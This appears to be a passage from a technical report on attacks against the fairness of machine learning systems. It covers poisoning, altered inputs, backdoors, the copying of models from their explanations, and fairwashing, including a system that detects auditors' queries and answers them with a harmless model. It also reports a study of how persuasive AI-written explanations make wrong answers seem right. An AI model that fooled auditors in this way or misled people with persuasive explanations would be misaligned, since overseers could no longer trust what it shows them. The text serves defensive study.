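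The organisation also decides whom to call an attacker. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish safety, which protects outsiders from the AI system, from security, which protects the system from malicious outsiders. Someone who interferes with a system because it harms them has a claim to protection on safety grounds but may look like a security threat. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, argue that defences against attacks can therefore help suppress dissent and block attempts to investigate a system. They add that people can use attacks for socially desirable purposes. For example, a patient could use membership inference to find out whether a company had trained a model on her records without permission.

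A defence usually works against a technique, whatever the motive of the person using it. If a developer makes face recognition resistant to disguises, the defence works against protesters as well as fraudsters. Before building it, the developer therefore has to consider whether anyone has a good reason to resist the system.

### People with a reason to resist

The main argument for defeating face recognition in a public square, whether with a mask or with printed spectacle frames, is privacy. Nobody asked the people walking through whether they agreed to be identified, and without a disguise they can refuse only by staying away. Unequal power strengthens the argument. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early forecast of how people might misuse AI, warned that states could use automated surveillance to suppress dissent. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, summarising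 a paper by Albert and colleagues, adds that only humans could once recognise faces, and that machines let a government do it on a scale that suits authoritarian control.

Tuovinen and Halunen point out that if legitimate authorities run facial recognition cameras under democratic supervision, deliberately confusing the system could count as malicious. This argument seems stronger against someone who tampers with the police watch list than against someone who hides their own face, since a passer-by whom nobody is looking for barely hinders the search. The more serious problem is that criminals can use the same methods. Glasses frames that protect a protester would also protect a wanted man, so publishing the design helps both. A disguise could also harm a third party if it made the system report that person's name instead of no match.

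Who counts as an attacker also depends on the setting. When a bank uses face recognition to control access to an account, the system protects the account holder, and a stranger who defeats it cannot claim to be defending their own privacy.

Artists who use Nightshade complain instead that developers take their work. *Nightshade* (2023), the paper that introduced the tool, shows how training on treated pictures can spoil an image generator's response to particular prompts. It suggests that such tools could push developers and the owners of pictures towards licensing. Tuovinen and Halunen explain that artists might want that leverage because developers face no consequences when their software ignores a voluntary request to leave pictures alone. In 2024, they called the law on training on these pictures a grey area, but argued that even if it were lawful, artists would have no duty to make it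 easy.

In the artists' favour, a treated picture on an artist's own website does nothing to a model unless a developer collects it and trains on it. But the damage then also affects people who never took anything, such as the image generator's customers and other artists who willingly licensed work to its developer. Saboteurs could use the same technique for reasons unrelated to consent, and *Nightshade* suggests that more powerful attacks may be possible. The case for the tool is much weaker when an artist sells a licence and then delivers treated pictures, because the buyer asked for permission.

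Two 2018 papers make a broader case for resistance, directed at optimising systems, which adjust things such as prices, routes or advertisements to serve a provider's goal. *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (2018) criticises fairness methods for relying on the provider to fix the harm, when the provider may be unwilling or unable to do so, and proposes giving the people affected ways to counter the system from outside. *POTs* (2018) calls these "protective optimization technologies" and says they could eliminate a harm, reduce it or shift it somewhere less damaging.

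Some attacks shift a harm onto third parties. Suppose a navigation app sends heavy traffic down a quiet street, and the residents divert it by reporting an accident that never happened. The traffic moves to the next street, where people had no say in the false report, just as the first residents had no say in the app's routes. The first residents may be right that the next street can cope better, but they are not impartial, and a false report could also delay an ambulance.

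The lender could face resistance too. Suppose a community adviser learns what makes the lender's model approve applicants and coaches people in the second group, turning 20 refusals into approvals. The second group now has 440 approvals to the first group's 500, which raises the disparate impact ratio from 0.84 to 0.88. The lender's fraud team might call this gaming, although it improves the fairness metric. If the adviser helped people include genuine income they had left out, the lender has gained good customers. If the adviser taught them to invent income, some will have loans they cannot repay, and the deception is still wrong even though the ratio improved.

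### Telling objectors from attackers

No single question separates an objector from an attacker, but several help. Does the person change only their own face, data or work? Who bears the harm, and did they have any say? Is the person trying to be left alone, or to obtain something that belongs to others? The answers differ a good deal between cases:

| Case | What the person changes | Who else may be harmed | What the person gains |
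|---|---|---|---|
| Disguise in a public square | Their own appearance | Anyone the system names by mistake | Privacy |
| Wigs used in benefit fraud | Their own appearance, with fake licences | The public purse | Money |
| Nightshade on one's own website | Their own pictures | Developers who take them, and those developers' customers | Control over their work |
| False accident report | A shared map | Neighbours and other drivers | A quieter street |
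| Broker's employee | Other people's applications | Those applicants | Business for the broker |

Resistance is also easier to justify if the person had no effective way to refuse or complain and the public cannot challenge the authority behind the system, for example in court or at an election. Even then, no one is entitled to harm bystanders.

Secrecy is of limited use as a test for who counts as an attacker, because fraudsters and protesters who fear arrest both hide what they are doing. A security team will also rarely know someone's motive when it detects an altered input, so these questions are more useful for setting policy in advance than for judging each alert.

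The best way to reduce justified resistance is to give people an alternative that works. For artists, that means an opt-out that developers must obey, since Nightshade appeals to them partly because existing opt-outs are voluntary. At an entrance with face recognition, a member of staff could check documents instead. An opt-out is harder to provide in a public square, because people would have to supply a face scan for the system to recognise and ignore them. It may be better there to leave recognition off unless a court approves a particular search. For the residents in the traffic example, the app's provider could accept complaints about a route and answer them within a fixed time.

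The lender can offer an appeal in which a person reviews the decision and the applicant sees the information the model scored. This would also help against the broker's employee, because the applicant is most likely to notice that someone has changed their stated income. Fraudsters can appeal too, so the reviewer would need to check any correction against payslips or bank records before accepting it.

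## Keeping a fairness guarantee when data or inputs are attacked

An appeal can correct one applicant's file, but some attacks gradually harm one group while leaving every file looking normal. An outsider can do this by poisoning a model's training data or altering the inputs it later scores. Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect either attack because it doesn't show which group the errors affect.

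Suppose an attacker makes the invented lender's model refuse 20 people in the second group who would have repaid, and approve 20 people in the first group whom it had wrongly refused. This adds 20 mistakes and removes 20, so accuracy doesn't change. But approvals rise from 500 to 520 in the first group and fall from 420 to 400 in the second, so the disparate impact ratio drops from 0.84 to 0.77, below the lender's minimum.

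### Poisoned training data

*Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) was an early study of poisoning meant to widen gaps between groups rather than lower accuracy. The attack worked even when the attacker could not see the target model and used a substitute model to prepare the poisoned data, so keeping a model secret is not enough to protect it.

*Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning* (Kasyap, Fang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that accuracy can hold steady while fairness worsens. In federated learning, several participants train a shared model by sending updates without sharing their data. A malicious participant can send an update that is accurate but deliberately unfair. On US census income records, two such participants widened the gap between groups in favourable predictions from 37.1 to 49.8 percentage points, while accuracy went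 from 70.8% to 71.3%. Accuracy was a weak measure here, since a model that always predicted low income would be right about 75% of the time. The attack was much easier to notice when participants held data on different groups, because accuracy then fell from 72.3% to 50.3%.

Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, poisoned four simple types of model trained on data about credit, drug use and reoffending. Their attack widened the gap between the sexes by 11 to 79 points, but it lowered accuracy by 4 to 42 points, which many developers would notice. Those figures are for an attacker who can add as many records as the dataset already holds. Few practitioners in Grosse and colleagues' survey would have given an outsider that much access.

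Using a fairness method does not necessarily make a developer's model safer. *FR-Train* (2020) reports that changing the labels on 10% of the training data made one such method less accurate and less fair. *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (2020) found that the more strictly a model had to equalise error rates between groups, the more damage poisoning did. Poisoning was most effective among records from the smallest group that had that group's rarest label. The model then performed worse on the majority to match its distorted results for the minority. It still met the fairness limit on the training data but not on clean test data, so a developer who checked only the training data would have missed the problem.

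### Altered inputs

The second kind of attack alters a model's inputs after training. In *To be Robust and to be Fair*, Chai and Wang (2023; a later version appeared at a 2025 conference) tested a model that predicts sex from photographs of celebrities. On ordinary photographs, its true positive rate (the share of positive cases it recognises) differed by 3 points between younger and older people. After a small change to each photograph, the difference was 86 points. Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Demographic Fairness in Face Attribute Recognition*, also developed such an attack and a training method to resist it.

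Experiments like Chai and Wang's alter every test input in a direction that depends on the person's group. To do this, an outsider would need to control something like the camera or the software that passes pictures to the model. The broker's employee, with 20 files a month, could move a group's approval rate by only 2 points.

A backdoor combines the two kinds of attack, because the attacker first corrupts the model and then triggers the bad behaviour with a chosen feature in the input. *FIDA* (2026) studies backdoors in face analysis whose triggers include glasses, facial hair and eyebrow appearance. Some groups have these features more often than others, so a backdoor could harm one group even when nobody is trying to activate it. *FIDA* does not measure how often this would happen.

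### Robust accuracy by group

Robust accuracy is the share of cases a model still gets right under attack, for a stated attack budget. Like ordinary accuracy, it can hide a gap between groups when reported only as an average. Suppose a model has a robust accuracy of 70% for a group of 800 people and 45% for a group of 200. It gets 560 and 90 cases right, which is 65% of the 1,000 overall. A report that gave only that average would not show that the model does much worse for the smaller group.

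The average can also improve while the gap widens. If a new version of the model scores 75% for the larger group and 35% for the smaller, the average rises to 67%. A team that chose models by their average would pick the new version, even though an attacker could cause mistakes for 130 of the 200 people in the smaller group instead of 110.

### Adversarial training and its uneven gains

The main way to raise robust accuracy is adversarial training. At each step, the training software searches for the small change to each example that hurts the model most, then adjusts the model to do better on the changed examples. In symbols, it looks for the model f that minimises

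average over examples of [ the largest loss(f(x + δ), y) for any change δ no bigger than ε ]

where x is an input, y is the right answer and ε is the largest change the attacker may make. The part in brackets considers the worst case for each example, but the training then averages over all of them. With groups of 800 and 200, an improvement for the larger group counts four times as much as an equal one for the smaller.

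Adversarial training can benefit some classes more than others even when all are the same size. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports tests on a set of small pictures with equal numbers in each of ten classes. An ordinary model got every picture wrong under attack. After adversarial training, the model got about 66% of automobiles right under attack but only 17% of cats. Errors on unaltered pictures rose from 1.8% to 6.1% for automobiles and from 11.3% to 34.8% for cats. Both classes gained some robustness, so the clearer harm is the lost accuracy on unaltered cat pictures, which occurs even without an attack.

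Xu and colleagues prove that training a model to resist attack can shift errors from one class to another, in a simple case with two classes of equal size, one tightly clustered and the other spread out. An attack pushes each class towards the other. Near the boundary between them, the number of cases from the tight cluster grows faster, so minimising total errors under attack moves the boundary towards the spread-out class. On ordinary inputs, the tight class then has fewer errors than before and the spread-out class has more.

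Later work confirmed the pattern and proposed many remedies. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness* found that training against larger changes to the inputs widens the gap between classes. Xu and colleagues had already proposed limiting how far any class's error may exceed the average. Newer methods adjust attack strength for each class or focus on the weakest class.

In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) examined 17 public models trained on the same type of pictures, and cats were the weakest class in 13 of them. They conclude that more robust models tend to treat classes less equally, but their figures support this on only one measure, the gap between the strongest and weakest class, which tends to grow with average robustness. Inequality relative to the average tends to shrink. The weakest class usually gains as average robustness rises, though less than the strongest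 does. It scores 0.335 in the model with the highest average and 0.039 in the model with the lowest.

The evidence about cats also doesn't concern a protected group, and the evidence about groups of people is mixed. In Rivas and Frank's census experiments, the attack widened the gap between men and women. Adversarial training removed 86% of that increase in the simpler model and 90% in the small neural network, but it hardly changed the original gap. On ordinary data, it also appeared to increase the simpler model's equal opportunity difference from 12 to 17 points, although this figure varied by more than 4 points between runs.

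### Attacks on fairness and accuracy together

*On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy* (Chai, Jang and colleagues, 2025), the final version of Chai and Wang's study, argues that protecting a model's accuracy also helps protect its fairness. The argument starts from how each attack shifts people's scores. An attack on accuracy pushes everyone's score towards the wrong answer, while an attack on fairness raises scores in the advantaged group and lowers them in the other.

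| Person | Attack on accuracy | Attack on fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged group, should be approved | Lowers the score | Lowers the score |
| Advantaged group, should be refused | Raises the score | Raises the score |
| Disadvantaged group, should be refused | Raises the score | Lowers the score |
| Advantaged group, should be approved | Lowers the score | Raises the score |

For the people in the first two rows, attacks on fairness and attacks on accuracy are the same, so training against one protects against the other. For those in the last two rows, an attack on fairness makes the model's answers more correct, so it can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged.

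The theorems mainly concern people for whom the attacks differ. For such a person, the upper limit on an attack's effect is its effect on a similar person in the other group, plus an amount that grows with the distance between the two people. This assumes that the model's scores change smoothly as the inputs change. The limit is of little use for someone with no close counterpart in the other group, and lowering it does not prove that the actual damage falls.

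The defence combines adversarial training for accuracy with an existing fairness method. Chai and Wang tested three versions on four datasets. These are the results for the version that corrects biased training labels first, with the gap measured as a difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions:

| Dataset and groups | Largest change used in training | Gap with no attack, at 0.1 and at 0.5 | Accuracy with no attack, at 0.1 and at 0.5 |
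|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, by race | 0.2 | 5, 7 and 9 points | 80%, 80% and 77% |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.005 | 7, 40 and 84 points | 63%, 61% and 59% |
| Credit, by sex | 0.01 | 6, 17 and 67 points | 72%, 71% and 66% |
| Celebrity photographs, by age | 0.1 | 5, 16 and 44 points | 87%, 83% and 62% |

On the photographs, the difference in true positive rates under an attack of size 0.1 was 14 points with the defence and 86 without it. The defence also worked well for the census model, but not for the reoffending model. There the gap grew by 33 points while accuracy fell by less than 2, so monitoring accuracy alone would barely have revealed the problem. Chai and Wang had trained that model against changes of only 0.005, a twentieth of the attack's size, because that was the largest size at which training still worked.

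### Comparing the protections

The available protections rely on different assumptions about the attacker:

| Protection | Assumption about the attacker | Main cost | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data screening | Leaves detectable traces in the data and cannot reach the trusted records used for checking | Loses some honest records | As a gap on the trusted records, unless the attacker reached those too |
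| Training for the worst-off group | Cannot change group labels or add much data to small groups | Lower accuracy for other groups | As low robust accuracy in one group |
| Joint fairness and robustness objective | Uses attacks similar to those in training, and no larger | Lower accuracy even with no attack | As a gap that jumps when testers use larger attacks |
| Certified bound | Stays within the exact limit in the proof | Guarantees that are often too weak to be useful | Not at all, if the attacker goes beyond the limit |

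Ordinary data screening does not protect fair models well, according to *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022). The paper's alternative method removes suspicious records from one subgroup at a time, retrains the model and tests it on clean data, which helps locate the subgroup with the most poisoned data. In federated learning, the organiser can screen only the updates, because it never sees the data. Kasyap and colleagues tested FairFed, a method that gives less weight to participants whose models seem unfair. The fairness gap still grew from 36.8 to 49.8 points, almost the same increase as with no defence. *Fairis* (2026) instead limits how much any single participant can influence the model. This is more promising because it does not depend on recognising the attacker, though several malicious participants could still combine their influence.

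Screening can also be unfair. In *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?*, Rance and Svoboda (2025) describe a dilemma in which robust training methods may make a model unfair, but models trained without them are open to attacks that do the same. One likely reason robust methods can cause unfairness is that an honest participant who serves an unusual group can look much like an attacker.

Training for the worst-off group replaces the average loss in adversarial training with the loss of whichever group is doing worst. This directly addresses the problem of the group of 200, but it also gives more weight to the records in which poison does the most damage. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) reports that fairness methods can also make underrepresented groups easier to attack with altered inputs, by increasing those groups' influence on the model. A developer who trains for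 the worst-off group should therefore check the smallest group's data most carefully.

A joint objective can reduce accuracy, as Rivas and Frank found when they added a limit on the gap between men and women to adversarial training. At a middle setting, the limit roughly halved the simpler model's gap under attack, from 19.2 to 9.2 points. Balanced accuracy, which gives high and low earners equal weight, fell from 71.9% to 67.3%, still above an ordinary model's 64.1% under the same attack. With no attack, however, the ordinary model scored 76.5% and the protected one 69.1%. The lender would lose that accuracy in everyday use, so the protection makes sense only if an attack is reasonably likely or would do serious harm. With the strictest limit, the gap under attack almost disappeared, but balanced accuracy fell to 59%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

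Kasyap and colleagues also tested a joint method, FairTrade, which kept the gap to 8.4 points with two malicious participants. That was four times the gap with no attack, but far below the 49.8 points with FairFed.

A certified bound is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can do more than a certain amount of damage. The limits can be restrictive. A proof in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (2021) assumes the attacker can rewrite only randomly selected records, so it would not cover someone who chose records from the smallest group. Certificates for small groups can also be imprecise. Shah and colleagues calculate that, with 1,000 pictures in each of ten classes, their scores could be off by 0.069. The weakest class scored less than that in 7 of their 17 models, so the results do not establish that those classes have any certified protection.

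A small gap in error rates between groups does not by itself show that any of these protections has worked. In *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025), researchers corrupted the lung cancer labels of one sex in data from chest scans. The gap between men and women rose close to its maximum of 1, but it never exceeded 0.046 when the researchers first removed information about patients' sex from the inputs. However, if the model could not distinguish men from women, it was learning from contradictory labels and may have become worse at finding cancer in everyone. Hospitals would need to see the accuracy for each sex as well as the gap.

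The lender's best first investment is probably a set of trusted records with reliable group labels, stored where brokers and their employees cannot access it. Screening needs such a set, and without one the lender could not tell whether the other protections had failed.

### What the fairness principle contributes

As in an audit, the fairness principle helps here mainly because it requires measuring results by group. Without that requirement, a security team that found a robust accuracy of 65% might never check which groups make up the other 35%, and several of the attacks in these experiments would have gone unnoticed.

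But the principle doesn't settle hard choices between groups. Suppose the developer of the model with 70% and 45% robust accuracy could replace it with one that scores 62% and 58%. The new model would protect 26 more people in the smaller group and 64 fewer in the larger one. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off would choose the new model, someone who wants to protect as many people as possible would keep the old one, and both could call their choice fair.

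The principle also doesn't ensure that there is enough data to measure every group well. With 200 people, a robust accuracy of 45% has a margin of error of about 7 points. For a subgroup of 20, such as older women within that group, the margin is about 22 points, so the true figure could be from 23% to 67%. Image researchers have the same problem. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) reports the average for the weakest tenth of classes when there are only 50 or 100 test images per class, because a figure for the single weakest class would be unreliable. A developer can pool small groups of people in the same way, but the average may then hide a badly treated group again.

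## Choosing what to disclose and to whom

An average can hide a badly treated group, and people outside the lender can find that group only if the lender gives them figures, explanations or access to the model. These are all forms of transparency, but they help different people and expose different things to attackers. A lender that treats transparency as a single requirement could publish details that mainly help attackers and still tell a refused applicant nothing useful.

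### Four kinds of transparency

Explaining a decision mainly helps the person it affects. Someone refused a loan can correct a wrong income figure, dispute a reason or find out what would lead to approval. But someone posing as an applicant can collect explanations to learn which changes to an application alter the decision, and eventually to copy the model. The usual safeguard is to explain only real decisions, and only to people whose identity the lender has checked.

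Documentation that describes a system's purpose, training data, test results and known weaknesses helps buyers, operators and researchers judge whether the system suits a particular use. Documentation that described how many edits trigger an alert, or which applications the lender uses for retraining, would also help the broker's employee. Organisations therefore often publish a summary and keep such details in a restricted version, to the extent the law allows.

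Inspectors with access can test the system themselves, so the public doesn't have to rely on the lender's description of it. The main danger is that an intruder steals an inspector's password or copies of the records. To reduce this risk, inspectors can work on the lender's machines through accounts that expire. But a dishonest lender could then watch which cases they test and treat only those cases well.

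The fourth kind is publishing a model's code or its weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. With the weights, researchers can check a developer's claims without asking permission, and small companies can build on the model. But attackers can also run the model on their own computers as often as they like, without anyone seeing their failed attempts, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Developers have to test the model before release because they cannot recall the copies. Publishing only the code reveals less, but researchers can also verify less from it, since the same code trained on different data produces a different model.

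### Secrecy as a defence

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knew everything about it except the key. An army can replace a leaked key much faster than a leaked design. An open design also lets outside experts find and report flaws. Security engineers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle to computer systems in general.

Secrecy is a weak defence for machine learning models too, because an attacker can develop an attack on a substitute model and then use it against the real one, as in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*. The lender's assurance case should therefore not depend on keeping its model's workings secret.

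This doesn't mean the lender should publish its weights. Kerckhoffs assumed a small secret that the owner could easily replace, and a model has no such secret. A software company can usually fix a flaw by correcting the faulty lines and sending out an update, but a model's weakness to altered inputs can't be traced to particular lines of code. Retraining may reduce the weakness, though it often makes the model less accurate, and it won't fix copies that other people have already downloaded. Secrecy can delay attackers, which helps if the owner uses the time to monitor and retrain.

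Kerckhoffs's principle fits audits better. An auditor can publish the method and the metric and treat the test cases as the key, keeping them secret until the lender has answered and choosing new ones for the next audit.

### How explanation methods work

Suppose the lender scores applicants by subtracting twice their monthly debt payments from their monthly income, and approves anyone who scores at least $3,000. An applicant with an income of $3,400 and payments of $500 scores $2,400, so the lender refuses the loan.

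An attribution method divides responsibility for a score among the model's inputs, or features. SHAP is one of the best known, and *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, describes it in detail. For each feature, SHAP calculates how much the expected score changes when the feature's value becomes known, given each combination of the other features, and takes a weighted average of those changes. If the average applicant has an income of $4,000 and payments of $300, the average score is $3,400. This applicant's score is $1,000 below that average, and SHAP would attribute $600 of the difference to low income and $400 to high payments, provided the two features are unrelated.

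LIME, another attribution method, makes many altered copies of the application, has the model score them, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. Gradient methods calculate how fast the score changes with each feature. Here those rates are 1 for income and −2 for payments.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would reverse the decision. To find one, software looks for the smallest change to the application that would make the model approve it. This applicant could raise their income to $4,000 or cut their payments to $200. Such advice is useful only if the person can follow it. Popoola and Sheppard cite research on credit and reoffending in which some groups had to make larger and more difficult changes than others to get the same result.

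Example-based methods explain a decision by pointing to training records. Some select typical records, while others estimate which records influenced the decision most. A loan applicant might see the records of three past borrowers with similar finances who defaulted.

### What explanations give away

The two counterfactuals in this example are enough to copy the lender's rule. Each is an application exactly on the boundary between refusal and approval, one with an income of $4,000 and payments of $500, the other with $3,400 and $200. Income differs by $600 and payments by $300, so a dollar of payments must count twice as much as a dollar of income. Either application then gives the $3,000 threshold. Anyone who guessed that the rule was a weighted sum could work it out from a single refusal. With only yes-or-no answers, they would need many applications to locate the boundary as precisely.

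Attributions can reveal just as much. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, point out that the gradient explanation of a logistic regression, a standard type of credit-scoring model, is the list of its weights. One explanation therefore reveals the whole model except for a constant. For a more complex model, each explanation describes behaviour only near one application, so copying the model takes many of them. Even so, a limit of 100 queries protects the model less when every answer comes with an explanation.

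Example-based explanations are the most direct threat to privacy because, if the lender discloses a training record, an attacker doesn't need membership inference. Removing the name may not help if a neighbour recognises the mix of job, income and postcode. Attributions can leak membership more subtly, because scores may change differently around a record the model was trained on, and gradient-based attributions measure how scores change. The risk is probably small for a simple scorecard trained on thousands of people, and larger for a complex model that has partly memorised its data. It is also likely to be greater for people in small groups, because the model has few similar records to learn from.

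For complex models, Tuovinen and Halunen may be right that such leaks are not a true trade-off. But a complete and accurate explanation of a simple model is a copy of that model, so the lender has to choose how much of the explanation to give each person.

### Fair explanations of unfair models

Fairwashing means presenting an unfair system as fair through selected evidence or misleading explanations. *Fairwashing* (2019) describes how the owner of an unfair model can build a simpler model that agrees with it in most cases but scores better on a fairness metric, then present the simpler model as an explanation of the original. The paper's algorithm, LaundryML, searches for lists of if-then rules that can serve as the simpler model.

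An explanation that matches most of the lender's decisions can still be false and hide discrimination, so high agreement offers little protection. Suppose the lender approves 500 applicants in the first group and 320 in the second, a disparate impact ratio of 0.64. A false explanation that presents 80 of the second group's refusals as approvals would raise the apparent ratio to 0.8 and still match 96% of the 2,000 decisions. The follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), found that such explanations also work for people whose data was not used to build them, so asking the lender to explain some new cases might not expose the deception.

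Anders and colleagues show how to change the explanation without changing any decisions. Their example is a bank whose model gives an applicant's sex a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1, with both features on a similar scale. A gradient explanation would reveal the discrimination at once. The bank then adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 40% of income, and adds this term to the score:

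1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes)

The term is always zero, so every applicant gets the same decision as before. But the weights are now 0.9 for sex, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, which makes sex look trivial. An inspector who knew how taxes relate to income could combine their effects and see that they nearly cancel out. With hundreds of related features, this would be much harder.

They propose removing from the explanation any direction in which real data never vary. In the bank's case, this brings the weights back to 0.9 for sex, about 0.09 for income and about 0.03 for taxes. In their experiments, it made explanations significantly harder to manipulate, but someone first has to work out from the data which directions to remove.

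A system can also deceive auditors by recognising their queries. SHAP and LIME query a model with artificial combinations of features that few real applicants would have. Popoola and Sheppard describe an attack by Slack and colleagues in which a system detects such queries and answers them with a harmless model, but uses a biased model to make decisions about real people.

### What the impossibility results prove

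Post-hoc explanation methods explain a model after it has been trained. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that these methods are "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness", meaning fairness in the reasons for decisions as well as in the results. They argue that any method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs will give the same explanations for some fair model and some unfair model.

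Popoola and Sheppard's proof sketch describes a model that behaves fairly on the auditor's queries and unfairly on live applications, which requires the two sets of inputs to differ. If the auditor uses real applications and the lender cannot tell which ones, the construction fails. The sketch therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that nobody can certify a model using only queries its owner can recognise. They also say that auditors who rely on explanations get a "lower bound" on fairness. But a lower bound would guarantee that the model is at least as fair as it looks, and fairwashing removes that guarantee.

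The survey overstates what some of its cited papers prove. Its introduction credits Anders and colleagues with a general proof that post-hoc methods cannot reliably distinguish fair models from unfair ones. The theorem covers only three specific methods and assumes that real data occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs. A later passage corrects this, describing the work as specific attacks rather than a universal theorem.

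The survey also says that detecting fairwashing is NP-hard, which would mean that no known method could do it efficiently in every case. It cites *Deceptive Alignment Monitoring* (Carranza, Pai and colleagues, 2023), but that is a short position paper about watching for AI models that hide their aims, and it doesn't discuss fairwashing. The survey does report a real hardness result by Kearns and colleagues, but it is about checking outcomes across a very large number of subgroups.

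Two other papers give stronger reasons to doubt attributions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) covers a class of methods that includes SHAP. It proves that two models can give an applicant the same attribution for income even if a small raise would increase the applicant's score in one and lower it in the other. Someone with only the attribution could do no better than guess which model the lender used.

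*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that rankings of features by importance can be unreliable even when everyone is honest. If two features are closely related, such as income and taxes, equally accurate models may rank them in opposite orders. No method can then rank both features, match every model, and give the same order each time. Lean, a proof-checking program, has verified the core proof. An auditor who sees the ranking change after retraining should therefore not treat that alone as a sign of tampering.

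An auditor can still use other evidence. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) tests whether a company's answers are consistent with a second, imperfect source. In experiments on census income data, the company changed just enough answers to reach a disparate impact ratio of 0.8. The test caught the company 80% of the time when it flipped answers at random, but only 57% when it shifted scores. Two independent tests would raise the lower figure to about 82%.

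### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

An explanation can also mislead people about whether an answer is correct. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) asked 205 people, recruited from a US university and an online work platform, to rate their trust in 40 answers each from 1 to 7 and give the main reason for each rating. The questions came from a standard set of multiple-choice tests. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. A language model had written an explanation for each answer, and the explanations varied in their reasoning, evidence, tone and format.

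In about 65% of cases, that reason was the explanation itself. In those cases, wrong answers scored 4.53 on average and right ones 4.59, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When people relied on their own knowledge, wrong answers scored 4.47 and right ones 5.76.

The near-tie is less alarming than it appears, because people who can tell that an answer is wrong may give their own knowledge as the reason, which takes them out of the comparison. Across all cases, right answers scored 0.37 points higher than wrong ones, so participants did distinguish them, though not well. The study did not compare persuasive explanations with plain ones, so it cannot show how much the persuasion added.

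People were misled most on hard questions and in some subjects:

| Questions | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Hard | 4.73 | 4.53 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |

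Participants aged 18 to 24 rated wrong answers only 0.14 points below right ones, while those aged 65 and over, a small group, rated them 1.07 points below. The gap was 0.19 points for people with the least formal education and 0.56 for those with a bachelor's degree. People who already trusted AI, whom Fan and colleagues also count among the most vulnerable, gave wrong answers higher scores than other groups did. But their gap was 1.17 points, so they were better than most at telling right answers from wrong ones.

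The two most persuasive styles combined citations or statistics with a neutral tone. With the top-ranked style, wrong answers scored 0.91 points higher than right ones. But the study tested 126 style combinations, with about 49 ratings of wrong answers for each, so some of the ranking is probably luck. Participants also rated test answers with nothing at stake, and doctors or loan officers might behave differently.

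### Checks, simpler models and limits

Fan and colleagues propose checking every number and citation in an explanation against a reliable source, then labelling or blocking any that fail. They have not tested this, and a genuine citation can still accompany a wrong conclusion. The lender has an easier check. If it plans to tell an applicant that an income of $4,000 would lead to approval, it can rerun the application with that income before sending the letter. It could also promise to honour the result for a fixed period, so that a false explanation would cost it money.

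A more thorough answer is to use a model people can read directly, such as a scorecard or a short list of rules. Popoola and Sheppard favour such models for high-stakes decisions because the model is its own explanation. Using one rules out fairwashing by explanation only if the lender uses the model it shows, so an inspector should recompute a sample of past decisions. A readable model can still be unfair, for example by giving weight to postcodes, but the unfairness is easier to find.

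Readable models are also easy to copy and to game. For the lender, these risks seem acceptable, because it can check incomes against payslips, and a rival who copies its scorecard does applicants little harm. The same choice would be a mistake for a phishing detector, because attackers write the messages it judges and would use its rules to evade it.

Limits on queries help when a model has to stay private. A lender could give each applicant one counterfactual instead of two, which would leave many possible decision rules consistent with the answer. But a broker could combine the counterfactuals in many clients' letters, so the limit should count a broker's clients together. An inspector may need thousands of queries, so a single limit for everyone would either block the audit or fail to slow an attacker.

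That is the main reason for tiered access, in which each audience gets only the detail it needs. The lender could also use tiers as an excuse to hide embarrassing results. To prevent this, it should record its reason for withholding each item from the public and show the withheld material to at least one outside inspector.

| Audience | What the lender discloses | Main risk | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
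| Refused applicant | The main reasons, the information the model scored, and one change that would lead to approval | False reasons, or someone collecting letters to copy the model | Identity checks, a rerun of the decision with the suggested change, and limits that count a broker's clients together |
| General public | The system's purpose, its fairness metric and threshold, and results for each group | Figures chosen to flatter the lender, or details that help someone plan an attack | A choice of metric published before the results, with alert settings left out |
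| Inspector | The live model, training records, full documentation and past decisions | Stolen access, or a lender that recognises the test cases | Expiring accounts, and secretly chosen cases from decisions the lender can no longer change |
| Approved researcher | A limited number of queries, with explanations but no training records | Model extraction and membership inference | A signed agreement, a query limit and monitoring for unusual patterns |
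| Anyone who downloads it | Code, without the weights or training data | Attacks prepared on a similar model | A security review before release, and no reliance on secrecy in the assurance case |

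## Combining protections that weaken one another

The lender now has a fairness metric, defences against altered data and a plan for explaining refusals. It may also want to keep people's records private. These protections all affect the same model, so strengthening one can weaken another. A team that tests each separately will not notice when this happens.

### Overfitting and memorisation

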